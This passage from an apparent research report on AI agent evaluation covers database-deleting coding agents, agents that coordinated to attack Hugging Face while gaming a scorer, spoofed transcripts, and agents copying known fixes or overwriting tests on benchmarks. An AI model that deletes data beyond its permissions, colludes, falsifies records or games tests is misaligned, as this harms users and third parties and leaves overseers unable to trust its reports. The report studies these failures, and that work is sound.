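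The two time bands also allow a rough check of Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so if agents succeed on 46% of shorter tasks, they should succeed on about 21% of longer ones. The reported rate is 35%. For March, the model predicts 5%, and the reported rate was 13%. As in METR's data, success falls more slowly than the model predicts. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, and so would researchers delegating long tasks only when they suit an agent.

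Such choices also make the rise since March harder to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so better decisions about what to delegate could account for some of the improvement. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new model would remove this problem, but the result would be a benchmark rather than a measure of real use.

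Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and Claude itself provided some of the ratings. OpenAI's 46% is based on a different definition of success, so the two figures can't be used to compare how capable the companies' agents are.

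Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its index of general ability.

### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the customer data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* describes how it happened:

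1. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential did not match.
2. It used an access token that had much broader permissions than the work required.
3. With that token, it sent the cloud provider a command that deleted the production database, which held the live data.
4. The same command deleted the backups stored with the database.

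An AI coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The cloud provider's chief executive later helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

The agent made a serious mistake, but the extent of the damage depended on the tools. A token limited to the test system would have blocked the command, and separate backups would have made recovery much easier. The loss of the backups resembles the hidden workflows in World of Workflows, where one permitted action sets off changes elsewhere, although deleting a live database would have been a disaster even if the backups had survived.

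The agent later wrote a statement that Live Science quoted in its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The statement is weak evidence about what led to the command, because a language model can write a plausible confession from the conversation and the visible damage, whatever the actual cause.

In an earlier case, from July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", an explicit rule against making any changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's access. The published account does not establish whether the agent lost track of the rule or disregarded it while it was still in the agent's context.

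Both accounts come largely from the people who suffered the loss. They show that an agent with enough access can destroy live data, but not how often this happens. Estimating a rate would require counting the sessions in which agents had similar access and did no damage, and those are rarely reported. Researchers could test whether the long session contributed by recreating the situation with dummy data and giving an agent the same mismatched credential many times, both in fresh sessions and after hours of other work.

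### Agents that attacked an outside platform

In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but they began to communicate through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the incident and published their findings in August.

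Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheated results. The attack was part of this effort, and the agents' main motive appears to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

This was reward hacking on a scale that tests of single agents don't capture. The message board let agents build on each other's discoveries, so a method that one agent found could spread to hundreds. Agents inherited ways to cheat, much as agents in the coding benchmarks inherit defects from earlier steps. The difficulty of the work did not cause the failure, and more skilled agents might have made the outcome worse.

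The 700 participants are not evidence that an agent has a 58% chance of joining such an attack, because they shared information and influenced one another. Their actions are closer to one large event than to 700 separate ones. The incident also took place in a test of hacking skills, so the agents had the tools and a reason to look for weaknesses, unlike an agent that edits spreadsheets.

The investigation also raises a problem for studies that rely on step-by-step records. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Researchers who label failed runs usually assume the record is accurate, which is safe only if the agent cannot alter it. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to reconstruct an incident involving more than 70,000 messages, so they could not have read everything closely.

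In October 2026, agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website. As in the July incident, agents under test had reached a real outside system.

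## Audits of the benchmarks: when a pass or a fail is wrong

A benchmark's verifier can reject correct work (a false failure), which makes a step look too hard for the agent. It can also accept work that is wrong or that the agent copied (a false pass), which can hide a defect that later steps build on.

### Correct work that fails

Before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. They flagged 38.3% for descriptions that left out too much and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. In one task, the agent has to fix a scikit-learn function that ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers agreed on in a discussion the agent never sees.

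These percentages probably overstate the share of unfair tasks, because OpenAI used the most severe of three developers' ratings for each task. If each developer wrongly flagged 10% of fair tasks, independently of the others, 27% of fair tasks would get at least one flag (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted this risk to get a set it could trust, and filtered out 68.3% of the tasks. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set of 500 tasks, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the gain did not come only from dropping hard tasks.

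Many faults survived the filter. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task in the Python tool pylint import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

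OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model, but Claude Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%. If it attempted all 500 tasks, it failed about 23, so it passed at least 59 of the 82 faulty ones. An agent can sometimes meet an unstated requirement by following a project's conventions, but it may also remember the original fix.

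### Memorised fixes and a second audit

OpenAI tested whether three models had memorized the tasks by having GPT-5 question them about each task for up to 15 turns. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's description and its fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included the fact that version 4.1 of Django, a web framework, had introduced a setting that the tests required but the description did not.

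The models had therefore seen at least some of the solutions in training. The audit doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation.

It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which can raise scores by letting incomplete work pass.

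### Wrong work that passes

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten of them. Seven had faults in how they judged results, and seven had faults in the tasks, such as shortcuts. The researchers then estimated how much some of these faults mattered:

| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect |
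|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes when the correct outcome is no change | an agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | an agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in an input but not its shape or memory layout | correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader accepts padded answers and some empty ones | scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
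| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites have changed since the tasks were written | one agent's score 28 points too low |

The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from rechecking the work of actual agents, while the τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show only what an agent could gain from each benchmark's fault. On τ-bench, an agent that reads the policy and correctly refuses to change a non-refundable ticket deserves its pass, so the fault inflates a capable agent's score by much less than 38 points.

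Even a few false passes can reorder a leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which wrong patches passed the tests on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Correcting for weak tests changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

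Maintainers also reviewed a set of human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted has an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

Only part of that gap consists of false passes. Some patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others fixed the bug but didn't follow the project's style, which SWE-bench was not designed to measure. The agents also had only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

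METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The maintainers found valid patches for only 1 of the 27 issues, and the 95% interval for that share is about 1% to 18%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI counted tasks with a faulty test or description, and an agent's patch for such a task can also be wrong. OpenAI also examined only tasks that a strong model kept failing.

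### How often agents look up the answer

The rate of reward hacking depends heavily on what the agent can access. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding-agent vendor Cursor, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project history stored with the task. When Jain removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

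The share of passes that involve copying overstates how much copying inflates a score. Runs with a retrieved fix supplied about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points (0.63 × 87.1), but its score fell by only 14 points without retrieval, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar result from another run of the benchmark. A model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and with GitHub blocked it still solved 237 of them.

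The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under Jain's restrictions, so newer Claude models seem to look up answers more often. Jain found no such increase in GPT models. Telling a model to keep working without stopping also led to more attempts to look up answers.

The rate was much lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, classifies 24 of one model's 500 passing runs (4.8%) as reward hacking. These 24 runs were concentrated in 10 of the 89 tasks. In eight runs, the agent read the expected answer in a script that the task's authors had left in place, and in four it downloaded the benchmark's own solution. Counting all 24 as failures would lower the model's score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

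Closing the leaks seems to reduce reward hacking. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used exposed solutions through project history or web search. The developers removed the history leaks, and a later review found no significant reward hacking in their own models' runs.

Few rates have been measured for tasks that last many hours. The 4.8% may be too low for such tasks, because a longer run gives an agent more time to look for a leak, as the agents on ExploitGym did for days.

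### Real customers in place of simulated ones

A model that plays the customer can also distort a score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had passed in all five. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% in simulation, and it was 45.2% with American participants. The differences were larger at some difficulty levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those it had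 passed in 60% of simulated runs.

Some of this difference comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵). The task will then probably look easier in new runs, whether the customer is a person or simulated. Rerunning the same 18 tasks with a simulated customer would show how much of the difference is due to using people.

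The agent also did better with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), a gap that testing with a single simulated customer can't reveal.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that tested a newer agent, GPT-5.2, on all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people as customers. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and 77.8% with the simulator that gave the highest rate of the 31 tested. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators also gave higher rates than people did.

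Simulated customers tend to state every detail at the start. In their messages, 1% of GPT-4o's were short, compared with 29% of people's. Giving every detail at the start can hide interaction failures. For example, if the first message includes the order number, the test doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed that it was missing.

People also disagreed with the automatic grade. They considered 70.6% of the failed runs successful, and 33% of the passing runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. Not all of these disagreements are grading errors, because a customer may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids. A run can also fail because the customer makes a mistake. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators.

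### How little 20 or 70 tasks can separate

Even if every verdict is right, a score based on few tasks is imprecise. When an agent solves a share p of n tasks, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For two models that each solve about half of the tasks, this gives:

| Tasks | 95% interval around a score of 50% | Gap needed to separate two models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 72% | 31 points |
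| 70 | 38% to 62% | 17 points |
| 500 | 46% to 54% | 6 points |

The last column treats the two scores as independent. Comparing the models task by task is more precise, because both face the same tasks. Suppose model A solves 40 of 70 tasks and model B solves 33, with 12 that only A solves and 5 that only B solves. The difference is 10 points. Its 95% interval runs from −7 to 27 points if the scores are treated as independent, and from −1 to 21 if they are paired by task. Neither calculation rules out that the models are equally good.

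The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 (18.5%) and Gemini 4 Argon (10.1%) on Zeng and colleagues' 69 tasks is similarly uncertain. If the two scores are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 17 points. Running each task four times reduces the randomness of single runs, but not the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

### Ten stages and an imperfect verifier

Zeng and colleagues warn that mismatches between instructions and tests compound over a long task, because every step adds requirements. In an invented example, a task has ten stages, and a run passes only if the verifier accepts all ten. The verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct stages and wrongly accepts 10% of faulty ones.

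An agent that gets 95% of stages right will pass a given stage with probability

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936

Its recorded success rate on the whole task is then 0.936¹⁰, or about 52%, although it truly completes 60% of tasks (0.95¹⁰). The same calculation for a perfect agent and a weak one gives:

| Stages the agent gets right | Tasks truly completed | Tasks recorded as passed | Share of those passes that are false |
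|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 82% | none |
| 95% | 60% | 52% | 5% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 35% |

The same verifier lowers the scores of strong agents and raises those of weak ones.

The example assumes that the verifier's errors are random, but an unfair test rejects the same correct solution in every run. If 2% of stages had such a test, about 18% of ten-stage tasks would be impossible to pass, however many attempts an agent made. In the results, these tasks would look like tasks with one very hard stage.

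A false pass can also make an inherited failure look like a new mistake, because the records show the previous stage as correct.

### What newer designs have fixed

SWE-Bench Pro V2 repairs 391 of the original 731 tasks and drops another 89. The most common faults were in the grading software or the computing environment (247 tasks), followed by tests that required something the instruction did not state (141). To check each corrected instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or its fix wrote a solution from the text alone. The builders kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

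The new version also blocks web access and grades each patch in a fresh container. In the old version, an agent could replace Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and receive full marks. Claude Opus 5 now resolves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so the builders added a subset of 51 harder ones. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 differ by only three tasks on that subset.

Weak tests remain a problem. The engineers dropped 33 tasks whose tests checked too little, but they did not write new tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) then found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but only looked up the 16 queries that appeared in the tests. The audit supplies a tested repair for each of the 23 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, it found only 2 vulnerable tasks out of 62. These counts cover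 tasks where cheating would work and don't measure how often agents cheat.

Benchmark builders disagree about what to do when a test is too strict. SWE-Bench Pro V2 never changed a test to match an instruction, and dropped any task whose test was at fault. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead allows an "equivalent pass". If a patch appears to work but uses different names from the original fix, a model can rewrite the test, and the patch must pass the new version. This lets correct work pass when the original test would reject it, but a model that loosens a test too far creates a false pass, so a second model from a different company reviews each verdict.

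Wu and colleagues also vary how the simulated user speaks from turn to turn, following patterns in 20,859 real coding sessions. The user may describe the bug vaguely or blame the wrong part of the code. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest solve rate after one turn (31.9%), but GPT-6 Astra had the highest by the eighth (81.9%), so the ranking depends on how long the conversation lasts.

More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* and defined what code they would accept into their own projects, to narrow the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge. Cognition reports an 81% lower rate of false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run scores zero if it is flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of runs it scores zero for reward hacking.

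None of these measures removes what a model learned in training. Using private code, as Real-SWE does, largely avoids this problem, but Real-SWE has only ten tasks.
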